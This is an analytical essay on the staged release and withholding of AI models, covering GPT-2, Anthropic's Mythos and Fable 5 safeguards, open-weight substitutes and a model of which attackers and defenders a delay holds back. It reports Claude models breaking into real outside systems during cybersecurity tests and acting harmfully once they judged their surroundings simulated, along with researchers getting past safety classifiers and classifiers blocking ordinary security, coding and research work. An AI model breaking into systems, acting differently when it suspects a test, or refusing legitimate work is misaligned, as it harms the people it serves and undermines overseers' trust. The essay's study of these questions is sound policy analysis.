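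MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. The partnerships seem to have contributed more, because researchers with the full model could measure it directly rather than infer its behavior from how strangers used a smaller one.

### Was the caution needless?

Other groups caught up while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University also replicated GPT-2 that month, though neither had a background in language modeling.

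Several groups copied OpenAI's caution as well. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version of a conversational model based on GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, their news article generator. The startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model. When OpenAI published its report on August 20, nobody had publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size, though several groups could have. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The coordination had lasted six months, among a few research groups that knew each other and had little money at stake. Two days after the report, the Brown students put their full-size version online.

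Many researchers resented the decision at the time. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports their objection that they could not check OpenAI's results without the code and training details. The Brown students' success weakens this objection somewhat, but it also suggests that OpenAI was protecting the public from something two determined students could build.

A less charitable view is that the warning was good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, since both companies promoted the dangers of a model that hardly anyone could use. The article adds that the world welcomed GPT-3 enthusiastically and that society has adjusted to the flaws of later models, but it accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified.

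The publicity argument is hard to settle, because a company can be worried about a model and also enjoy the attention. OpenAI published its doubts and released the full model after nine months, which is at least consistent with a sincere experiment. The claim that the caution was needless relies on hindsight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless but that the concern was "highly reasonable" at the time, since OpenAI did not know what it had. He contrasts this with Mythos Preview, where Anthropic could point to a specific danger. His view seems right, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears, although nine months of caution would have been hard to defend if OpenAI had not used the time to study the model.

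OpenAI was also not looking for the danger that led companies to restrict their models in 2026. In February 2019 it listed deception and spam among the possible misuses and said there might be others it could not anticipate, but it did not list breaking into computer systems. In July 2019 a developer built Deep TabNine, which used GPT-2 to complete lines of computer code. Few people at the time would have seen this useful product as an early sign of models that find and exploit flaws in software. The staged release did expose the coding ability that later mattered, but nobody was treating it as a risk.

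### Finding no misuse and showing there was none

By August 2019, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 it had released. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. These findings supported the decision to continue the release, but they are weaker evidence than they seem.

OpenAI could not watch what people did with GPT-2, because it had published the weights. In May it had listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses", or educated guesses, among the factors it considered. It could look for machine-written propaganda online, but its own research showed that detectors were not accurate enough to find such text reliably, which makes its findings about misuse weaker evidence.

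How much to conclude from an unsuccessful search depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people are misusing a model. If a search would uncover the misuse one time in five, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 44%. If the search would uncover it nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9%. OpenAI's search in 2019 was probably closer to the first case. A company that hosts its model and can read the requests is much more likely to find misuse, though a careful attacker will try to make each request look like ordinary work.

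Even if nobody had misused the small GPT-2, that would have been weak evidence that nobody would misuse the full one. Criminals may ignore a model that doesn't save them any work, then start using a stronger one that does. The nine months between the two releases may also have been too short for people to find out what the small model was good for. The replications gave OpenAI a better argument for releasing the full model in November, because they reduced the risk that the release would add.

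### The Opus 4.7 trial

Anthropic ran a more deliberate experiment in 2026. When it limited Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, it said it would test new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, with safeguards that automatically detected and blocked prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. Security professionals whose work the safeguards blocked could apply to Anthropic's new Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic wrote that what it learned from the safeguards' real-world use would help it work toward a broad release of Mythos-class models.

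Testing safeguards on a weaker model first is sound, because an attacker who gets past them gains less. Anthropic reduced the risk further by experimenting, during training, with ways to limit Opus 4.7's hacking skills in particular. On CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the blogger jcmunera. But using a less capable model also made the trial less realistic. A skilled attacker had little reason to spend weeks getting past the safeguards of a model that was no better at hacking than its predecessors, so the people Anthropic most needed to learn about may have stayed away.

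Most of the public evidence about the result concerns false alarms. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, citing The Register, counted more than 30 complaints in April on the page for reporting problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users said Claude had blocked ordinary software work, structural biology, prompts in Russian and teaching material on security. Some said that when they used the API, Claude had ignored exemptions Anthropic had already approved.

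Thirty complaints do not give an error rate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many harmless requests went through. Complaints had also been rising since October 2025, so the new safeguards cannot have caused all of them. But the complaints do show the kind of fault that a public trial is good at finding. An exemption that doesn't work through the API is an ordinary software problem, which thousands of customers will discover sooner than a small test team.

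Anthropic has said much less about whether the trial made the safeguards harder to break. Its launch post for Fable 5, eight weeks later, gave no separate results for the trial. In the post, Anthropic reported that one outside partner found Fable 5's protections against harmful cybersecurity requests stronger than those of any other model it tested, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short hacking task, and could start over or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. But most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic cautioned that they did not represent real attacks.

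These comparisons suggest that the safeguards improved between April and June, but not that the trial was the reason. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem. The extra staff alone could account for much of the improvement.

The trial also did not lead to more precise safeguards at the launch. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still obtains nothing harmful. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, despite the complaints about Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have learned from the trial where the false alarms were but not had time to remove them.

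Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, a weakness the trial had not revealed. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Opus 4.7, and concluded that the method had unlocked nothing that only a Mythos-class model could do. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

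If Anthropic is right, the case shows a weakness in testing safeguards on a weaker model. A trial on Opus 4.7 could not have shown Anthropic how strictly governments and researchers would judge Fable 5. Opus 4.7 could produce the same output, but hardly anyone would have been alarmed, because the reaction depended on what people feared Fable 5 could do.

The boundary became clearer with experience. By the autumn, Anthropic had listed work that anyone could do with its public models, such as reviewing code for security, finding flaws in their own source code and sorting through security alerts. It warned that the classifiers might still interrupt people who analyze malware or check whether an exploit works.

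The trial probably taught Anthropic a good deal about how much the safeguards inconvenience honest users, but little about how well they resist attackers. Programmers ask for similar help whether the model is Opus 4.7 or Fable 5, so false alarms on one are a reasonable guide to false alarms on the other. Attackers, however, have much more reason to try to bypass the safeguards on a model that is more useful to them.

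### When a stronger model leaves the trend

Developers who use one model to predict the next usually assume that progress will continue at about the same rate. One way to check this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic calculates its own version, partly from internal tests. A line fitted to the scores of its strongest models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above that line, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which puts it roughly five months ahead of the trend.

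The jump was larger in cybersecurity, the area that worried Anthropic most. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead.

Opus 4.7 was thus the last of the models that people would have expected from the old trend, and Anthropic was using it to prepare safeguards for a model that exceeded that trend. Anyone extrapolating from Opus 4.6 in February would have expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview in late summer or autumn, but Anthropic announced them on April 7.

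It is less certain that progress as a whole has sped up. Anthropic measured this by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the slope of the later part by the slope of the earlier part. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on the system card, gives the result as between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where Anthropic made the split. The range is so wide because the later part contains few models, so one unusually strong model can change its slope considerably. The score for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and a test on which a model gets nearly everything right can't measure how much better it could do. For a developer planning its next release, however, the uncertainty about the long-term trend matters less than the fact that a single model could be so far off it.

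A steady improvement in general skill can also cause a sudden change in which tasks a model can finish. An attack on a computer network takes many steps, and a failure at any of them may end it. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time. It will finish the attack about once in 87 tries (0.8^20). If its successor completes each step 95% of the time, it will finish more than one attack in three (0.95^20). People who had watched the first model for months would have seen almost nothing but failed attacks, with little warning of the change. This example is simplified, since a model can retry a step or find another route in a real attack, but the same sudden change can happen with any long task.

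Mythos Preview's skills seem to be partly of this kind. Axios reported that in Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows. A company that takes weeks to install security updates cannot tell from a ten-point difference on CyberGym how much that speed matters to it.

Results from a weaker model are therefore most reliable for predicting a stronger model's qualities when those qualities change gradually and show up in ordinary use, such as the credibility of GPT-2's articles or the false alarms on Opus 4.7. They are least reliable for predicting abilities that require a long chain of successes, and the behavior of people who only become interested once a model is good enough. The most serious misuse that companies worry about falls into this less predictable group.

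A developer can avoid some of the extrapolation by testing the stronger model itself before the public gets it. OpenAI did this with its partners in 2019, and Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when it released Opus 4.7. But a model that recognizes a test may act differently when the consequences are real. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation and ran newer models through it. The newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at concerning rates, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was cautious about how far these results would carry over to the real world. A developer may only learn how a model behaves there by giving some people real access.

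The claim that gradual release prevents sudden jumps is the hardest part of the argument to defend. A developer can decide how many people get a model and which features they can use, but it cannot fully control how much stronger the next model will be. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with its general programming ability. The company could still make the jump smaller for the public at first by restricting access and adding classifiers, but staff and partners who already had the model had experienced the jump by then.

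## Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model usually only delays the spread of a capability, because other developers will probably build something similar. During the delay, attackers can look for another model, and defenders can repair the weaknesses that the withheld model would expose. If attackers find a substitute within weeks while most defenders wait for the official release, withholding leaves the defenders worse off. A developer therefore has to consider whom the delay would hold back, even when the release itself is risky and regardless of its later effects.

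### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. How much attackers gain depends largely on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from each other anyway. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. That may exclude both leading intelligence agencies, which may not need the paper, and casual vandals, who may not understand it.

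Who is delayed depends on what the researchers withhold. A scientific insight would help capable groups that had almost reached it, working code would help less capable groups, and the weights of a trained model would help people who could not afford to train one.

Defenders gain only if a good defense exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can change.

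Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research harms security more often than publishing software flaws does. They thought both sides of the GPT-2 debate had relied too heavily on comparisons with computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the Brown students who replicated the model objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. But a month's delay makes sense only if someone can produce a fix in that time, and no one was going to fix the public's trust in written text in a month.

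The models of 2026 complicate this conclusion. Companies restricted them mostly because they could find software flaws, and software security is where openness had looked best. The case for openness depended on flaws being found slowly enough for programmers to keep up. A model that finds thousands of them in a few weeks can overwhelm the maintainers even if each patch is easy to write.

### What is the risk compared with?

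The attackers' alternatives are also central to a release's marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues proposed estimating this risk in six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence that the release would add to the risk, considers how easily new defenses could follow, and states the assumptions.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in early 2024, assesses two examples. It rates the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. It rates the risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because an open image model adapted to one person lets people with no skill make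 them, sometimes on a phone. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* cites several studies that found a significant rise in abusive sexual imagery due to the open release of image generators.

The judgment about software flaws came with three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. By 2026 that balance was shifting quickly. Defenders could still have better access, but only if someone arranged it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

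A model can also have low marginal risk because existing models are already risky. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how and troubleshooting needed to cause biological harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By that comparison, the release added very little risk. But the best models on the test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so the baseline was already a reason for concern.

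It also matters whether the models used for comparison will remain available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against judging an open-weight model only by comparison with other available models. If a developer publishes weights because a hosted model can do the same things, and the host later shuts that model down as too dangerous, the published copies remain. Tse and colleagues add that no comparison on the day of release can settle how much harm will follow. Citing the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they say that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains open to jailbreaks, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

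Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not rely on the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do, because if everyone expects someone else to publish, the field will end up publishing everything. This rule is good for a group that can coordinate, but it is less useful for predicting what one company achieves by acting alone, since attackers who already have an equivalent model lose nothing when that company holds its own back.

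Kapoor and colleagues do not offer marginal risk as a complete rule for release. Their method leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, the downsides of withholding it, and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns the question into a mathematical model. A laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defense, and Commey compares four ways of handling it:

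- **Controlled access:** the laboratory hosts the model and decides who may use it.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the laboratory publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the laboratory publishes them immediately with almost no safeguards.

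Three groups respond to the choice to release or withhold a model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a rival developer's model. Opportunistic attackers don't go to that trouble, but more of them appear as access becomes easier. Defenders are the many maintainers and organizations that each know and protect a different part of the world's software. They can look for substitutes too, though often with less money and fewer ways to get them.

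Commey gives sophisticated attackers and defenders each a substitution rate, which is one divided by the average number of years they need to get an adequate substitute. In the baseline, the attackers' rate is 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and the defenders' rate is 0.70, or about 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative and have not been measured. The model also assumes that a group still waiting is as likely to succeed next month as it was in the first month, so the waiting times are exponential and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t).

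When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Suppose rival releases alone would supply one in nine months on average (a rate of 1.33 per year) and theft alone would take four years (0.25 per year). The combined rate is 1.58 per year, an average wait of about seven and a half months. The laboratory can reduce the risk of theft, but even eliminating it would lengthen the average wait only to nine months, because the laboratory can't stop its rivals.

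Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers' substitution rate is higher than the defenders'. At the baseline rates, after a year of restriction, the attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute (e^(−0.95)) and the defenders have a 50% chance (e^(−0.70)). If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release would therefore have added more to the defenders' abilities by that date than to the attackers'.

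Different numbers can reverse this. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at only 0.2, release would add about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected abilities after a year as to the defenders'. Even if attackers find substitutes faster, they can gain more from release when the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

A higher rate of substitution among attackers doesn't show that release is better. Withholding delays opportunistic attackers most, because they have almost no substitutes and release would give them nearly the whole capability at once. A developer could reasonably keep a restriction that sophisticated attackers will get around in order to stop a much larger number of unskilled ones. This argument is strongest when a state already has an equivalent model. Withholding then takes nothing from the state and may deprive defenders of a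 useful tool, so it has to be justified by the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents.

Safeguards built to stop attackers can also delay defenders who have access to a model. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team wanted to use AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company. This is a single case, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused.

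### Will defenders finish before attackers catch up?

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders put protection in place in time. Users remain exposed until they install a fix, so it is not enough for defenders to receive the model or find a flaw. In Commey's model, defenders have to finish before attackers get a substitute and before the planned public release.

Let m be the defenders' deployment rate, s the attackers' substitution rate and t the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish in a brief moment around time u is m × e^(−mu) times the length of the moment. The chance that the attackers still have nothing at that time is e^(−su). Multiplying the two gives the chance that defenders finish at that moment and are still ahead. Adding up all the moments from the start of the window to its end gives:

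chance of success = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders finish before the attackers if the window never ends. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

Commey gives an example in which a long window does little good. Defenders take two years on average to deploy (a rate of 0.5 per year), attackers take three months on average to substitute (a rate of 4 per year), and the window lasts one year. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second part is about 98.9%. Multiplying them gives an 11% chance of success. Extending the window would hardly help, because the attackers will almost certainly have caught up within the first year.

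The same formula gives a rough estimate for the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5. Commey's baseline for m is 2.5 a year, so defenders take almost five months on average. Anthropic forecast that rival models would arrive in 6 to 12 months, and the nine-month midpoint gives a value for s of 1.33 a year. Both values are assumptions. Anthropic made its forecast eight weeks after the window opened, and the forecast was about AI companies, while attackers may be faster or slower.

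With these values, the chance of success is 0.65 × 0.48, or about 31%. There is about a 17% chance that attackers get a substitute first, during the window, and about a 52% chance that the window closes before either side has finished. Under these assumptions, the main problem is therefore that the window is short, and changing each assumption in turn confirms this.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance that defenders finish in time |
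|---|---|
| None (m = 2.5, s = 1.33, 63 days) | 32% |
| Attackers never find a substitute | 35% |
| Attackers take five and a half months on average | 30% |
| Defenders take a year on average | 14% |
| Defenders take five weeks on average | 77% |
| The window lasts a year | 64% |
| The window lasts seven days | 5% |

Over 63 days, the defenders' speed matters much more than the attackers'. The seven-day window roughly fits the 150 or so organizations that joined Project Glasswing on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out, though some of them may have had to wait for access. Anthropic says the software industry usually keeps a newly found flaw private for 90 days. The first partners had less time than that to deal with hundreds of serious flaws each.

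Anthropic's May 22 update allows a partial check on the value of m. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. If the reports were spread evenly over the 45 days since April 7, that share implies an m of about 2.5 a year, close to Commey's assumption. But Anthropic had been scanning open-source projects for a few months by then. If the reports were spread over 90 days, the implied m is only about 1.3, and the chance of success falls to 18%.

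Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably covers only flaws already fixed, which would leave out the slow ones. If the average held for all 530 flaws and the reports came in evenly over 45 days, maintainers should have patched about 70% of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

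The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. The count was low partly because many flaws were still within the 90-day period, and Anthropic probably missed patches that maintainers made without announcing them. Some partners also worked much faster than the volunteers. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But users still have to install a patch, which Anthropic acknowledged often takes a long time. On balance, the open-source evidence suggests that 2.5 is more likely to be too high than too low for the defenders who most needed help.

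The end of the window is also less clear than the formula assumes. In Commey's version, the laboratory publishes the weights, which gives attackers the full model. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, Anthropic instead released Fable 5 as a hosted model with classifiers and kept Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity restrictions, for approved organizations. The window therefore stayed open after June 9 except for attackers who could get past the classifiers. In this respect, the 32% understates the head start. But the classifiers also blocked defenders outside the program from the advanced work that the first partners could do, so most of the world's defenders did not get the full model on June 9 either.

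Commey recommends ending a window when results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than on a fixed date. That fits the numbers above, since a fixed date is most likely to fail when defenders are slower than the developer expected. Using results would also give outsiders something to check.

### How soon do substitutes appear?

Kimi K3, a very large model from Moonshot, shows why it is hard to say when a substitute has arrived. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026, opened hosted access immediately and published the weights on July 27, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that the model scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. Someone looking only at those scores would have concluded that the leading American models had lost their advantage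 in under four months.

In hacking tests, however, Kimi K3 trailed the best models. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to test whether models could build exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. On average, the best models built exploits that could run any code on the target for 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 built none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

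Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar result. Kimi K3 did much better than GLM-5.2 at sustaining a long attack but produced no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. That difference may not matter much to an attacker who can try ten times, at least against a small, poorly defended network like the simulated one, which had no active defenders. Kimi K3 was already a substitute for the closed models in that kind of attack, though not in writing advanced exploits.

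Other open-weight models reached different capabilities at different times. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tests of finding flaws. This gives some support to Schneier's view that Mythos Preview was not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities, though the exploit tests show that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, covered Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic also described as weakly safeguarded. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial interest in that finding.

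The closest match came in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model was the first open-weight model to equal Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Moonshot had announced in October that it had reduced the model's offensive abilities before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), but the model still had a great deal of offensive ability.

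| Open-weight model | Weights published in 2026 | Time since Mythos Preview | Evidence of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 13 | 67 days | Similar at finding flaws in targeted tests; reached step 11 of 32 in the simulated attack |
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | 111 days | Finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts; no full exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | About 20 weeks | Mythos-class hacking ability, according to Anthropic |
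| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | About 7 months | Comparable to Mythos 5 on three harder networks |

An open substitute took two to seven months to appear, depending on the task. The first such model arrived slightly earlier than the 6 to 12 months from June that Anthropic had forecast, though the forecast was about many companies having one. The best-equipped attackers may have had an equivalent sooner, since they could have stolen a model or secretly trained their own.

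AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the delay more systematically. In July it found that leading open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December AISI reported that the gap was broadly unchanged. It describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models. Suppose an open model arrived after five and a half months and no attacker had a substitute before then. Defenders working at Commey's baseline rate would have about a 68% chance of finishing by that point, roughly twice their chance in 63 days.

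Many people who can download a substitute may still be unable to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital has. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights lets other companies host the model, which should make it easier to rent over time. Prices can also fall very low. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Falling prices matter most for opportunistic attackers, because well-funded ones could already pay.

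### Which policy comes out best?

Commey scores each policy's value to society by taking the benefits of access and subtracting the harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. With the baseline numbers, the defender-first window scores highest and safeguarded open weights are close behind. Commey then repeated the calculation with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over a range for each input, and counted how often each policy scored highest. A second set of 2,048 combinations used wider ranges.

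| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Best in the main set | Best in the wider set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages count combinations that Commey chose, so the 43.6% is not the probability that developers should publish their weights. The percentages also change when the ranges change. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges but in 32.3% with wide ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights. Many results were also very close. The window was best in 642 combinations in the main set, but in 118 of those it led by less than 0.01 on the scoring scale.

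The results are more useful for finding out which facts matter. When Commey divided each input's range into quarters, controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations with the slowest attackers and 12.9% with the fastest, as one would expect if restriction is pointless when attackers can quickly find a substitute. The amount of opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter and 38.2% in the highest. The size of the benefits from wider access also mattered more than the attackers' speed. Besides whether China will soon have the same model, a developer therefore needs to know how many people would misuse the model if it were easy to get, and what honest users would do with it.

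This also explains why safeguards on open weights are worth having even though, as Commey accepts, sophisticated attackers will remove them. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3. In Commey's baseline, such safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less effective for defenders. With those figures, safeguarded weights come out well ahead of weights with almost no safeguards.

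The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for irreversibility, which reflects that nobody can recall copies of released weights. Commey sets it at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access. A defender-first window postpones this penalty but doesn't avoid it, because the weights still come out at the end. The best window in the baseline lasts 1.72 years, and at Commey's discount rate, postponing the penalty that long is worth about 0.17, almost four times the window's lead of 0.045 over immediate release. Without the penalty, immediate release with safeguards would have beaten that window.

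Nobody knows the right number. It depends on rare disasters that might become possible only because copies of a model persist, perhaps when someone combines it with tools that don't exist yet. Closed systems can cause lasting losses too, for instance if an attacker compromises a provider that thousands of organizations depend on, or if a government takes control of access. When Commey included such losses, controlled access came out best less often, in 12.7% of combinations at the high end of the range compared with 25.8% at the low end.

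### What the calculation leaves out

Commey treats access to a substitute as all or nothing, whereas the open models of 2026 replaced Mythos Preview for some tasks months earlier than for others. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders wait independently for a substitute, but a release like Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches both groups on the same day, and a leak could do the same. When one event supplies everyone, a difference in average substitution rates is less useful for predicting who gets ahead.

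The formula for the defender-first window is simplified in ways that probably make it too optimistic. It includes only a single representative defender, whose fix always works, and it leaves out both leaks by selected defenders and the help that defensive work can give attackers. Once a maintainer publishes a patch, for example, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. In one respect the formula is too pessimistic, because it doesn't count substitutes that other defenders find for themselves during the window.

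The laboratory also commits to its policy at the start and learns nothing while it waits. This leaves out one of the main reasons for staging a release, which is to see how people use the hosted version before deciding whether to publish the weights. Observing that use is more valuable when the developer is more likely to learn something that would change its decision.

Several of the most important inputs have not been measured. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months compares release dates, not the time a particular criminal group needs to get a working substitute. Nobody has published how long Glasswing's partners took to install fixes after getting access, or how many attackers would appear only because a model was easy to get. A developer could record how long its partners take during a defender-first window, since it already knows who they are.

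Commey ranks the policies by their value to society, but a company has other reasons for choosing one. Controlled access protects subscription revenue and gives the company data about how people use the model, whether or not the delay helps any defender. Publishing weights can weaken a competitor's product or make the company's own model an industry standard, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

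## Can an acceptable step be refused because of what may follow?

A developer can have good reason to refuse a harmless release if it makes a much worse one sufficiently more likely. Suppose a company's own rules allow it to sell a model that would help defenders and offer attackers little. The company might still hold the model back because the sales would pay for a dangerous successor, or because a rival would respond by dropping its safeguards. Companies do sometimes withhold models that their rules permit. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, although the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold. But this argument is easy to abuse, since anyone can imagine a disaster and trace it back to a decision they dislike.

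### The argument and its two forms

Much of the best work on such arguments comes from law. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A, which someone might like, materially raises the chance that other people will make a decision B, which that person opposes. For AI releases, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first step, A, is acceptable by itself.
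2. A later step, B, would be unacceptable.
3. Taking A makes it more likely that somebody will take B.
4. The extra expected harm from B is larger than the benefit of A.
5. Therefore, the developer should not take A.

The first three premises match the components that the economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, find in every slippery slope argument. The argument can work even if B is unlikely, but it also needs the fourth premise, because a very useful A may be worth a slightly higher chance of B.

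People often defend the third premise by saying that no principled line separates A from B. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* (Lister, 2006) examines two versions of this logical argument. In the first, A and B do not differ in any way that matters. If so, whatever is wrong with B is also wrong with A, and people can object to A without predicting what will follow. In the second, A and B do differ, but a chain of tiny differences connects them, so accepting A supposedly commits people to accepting B.

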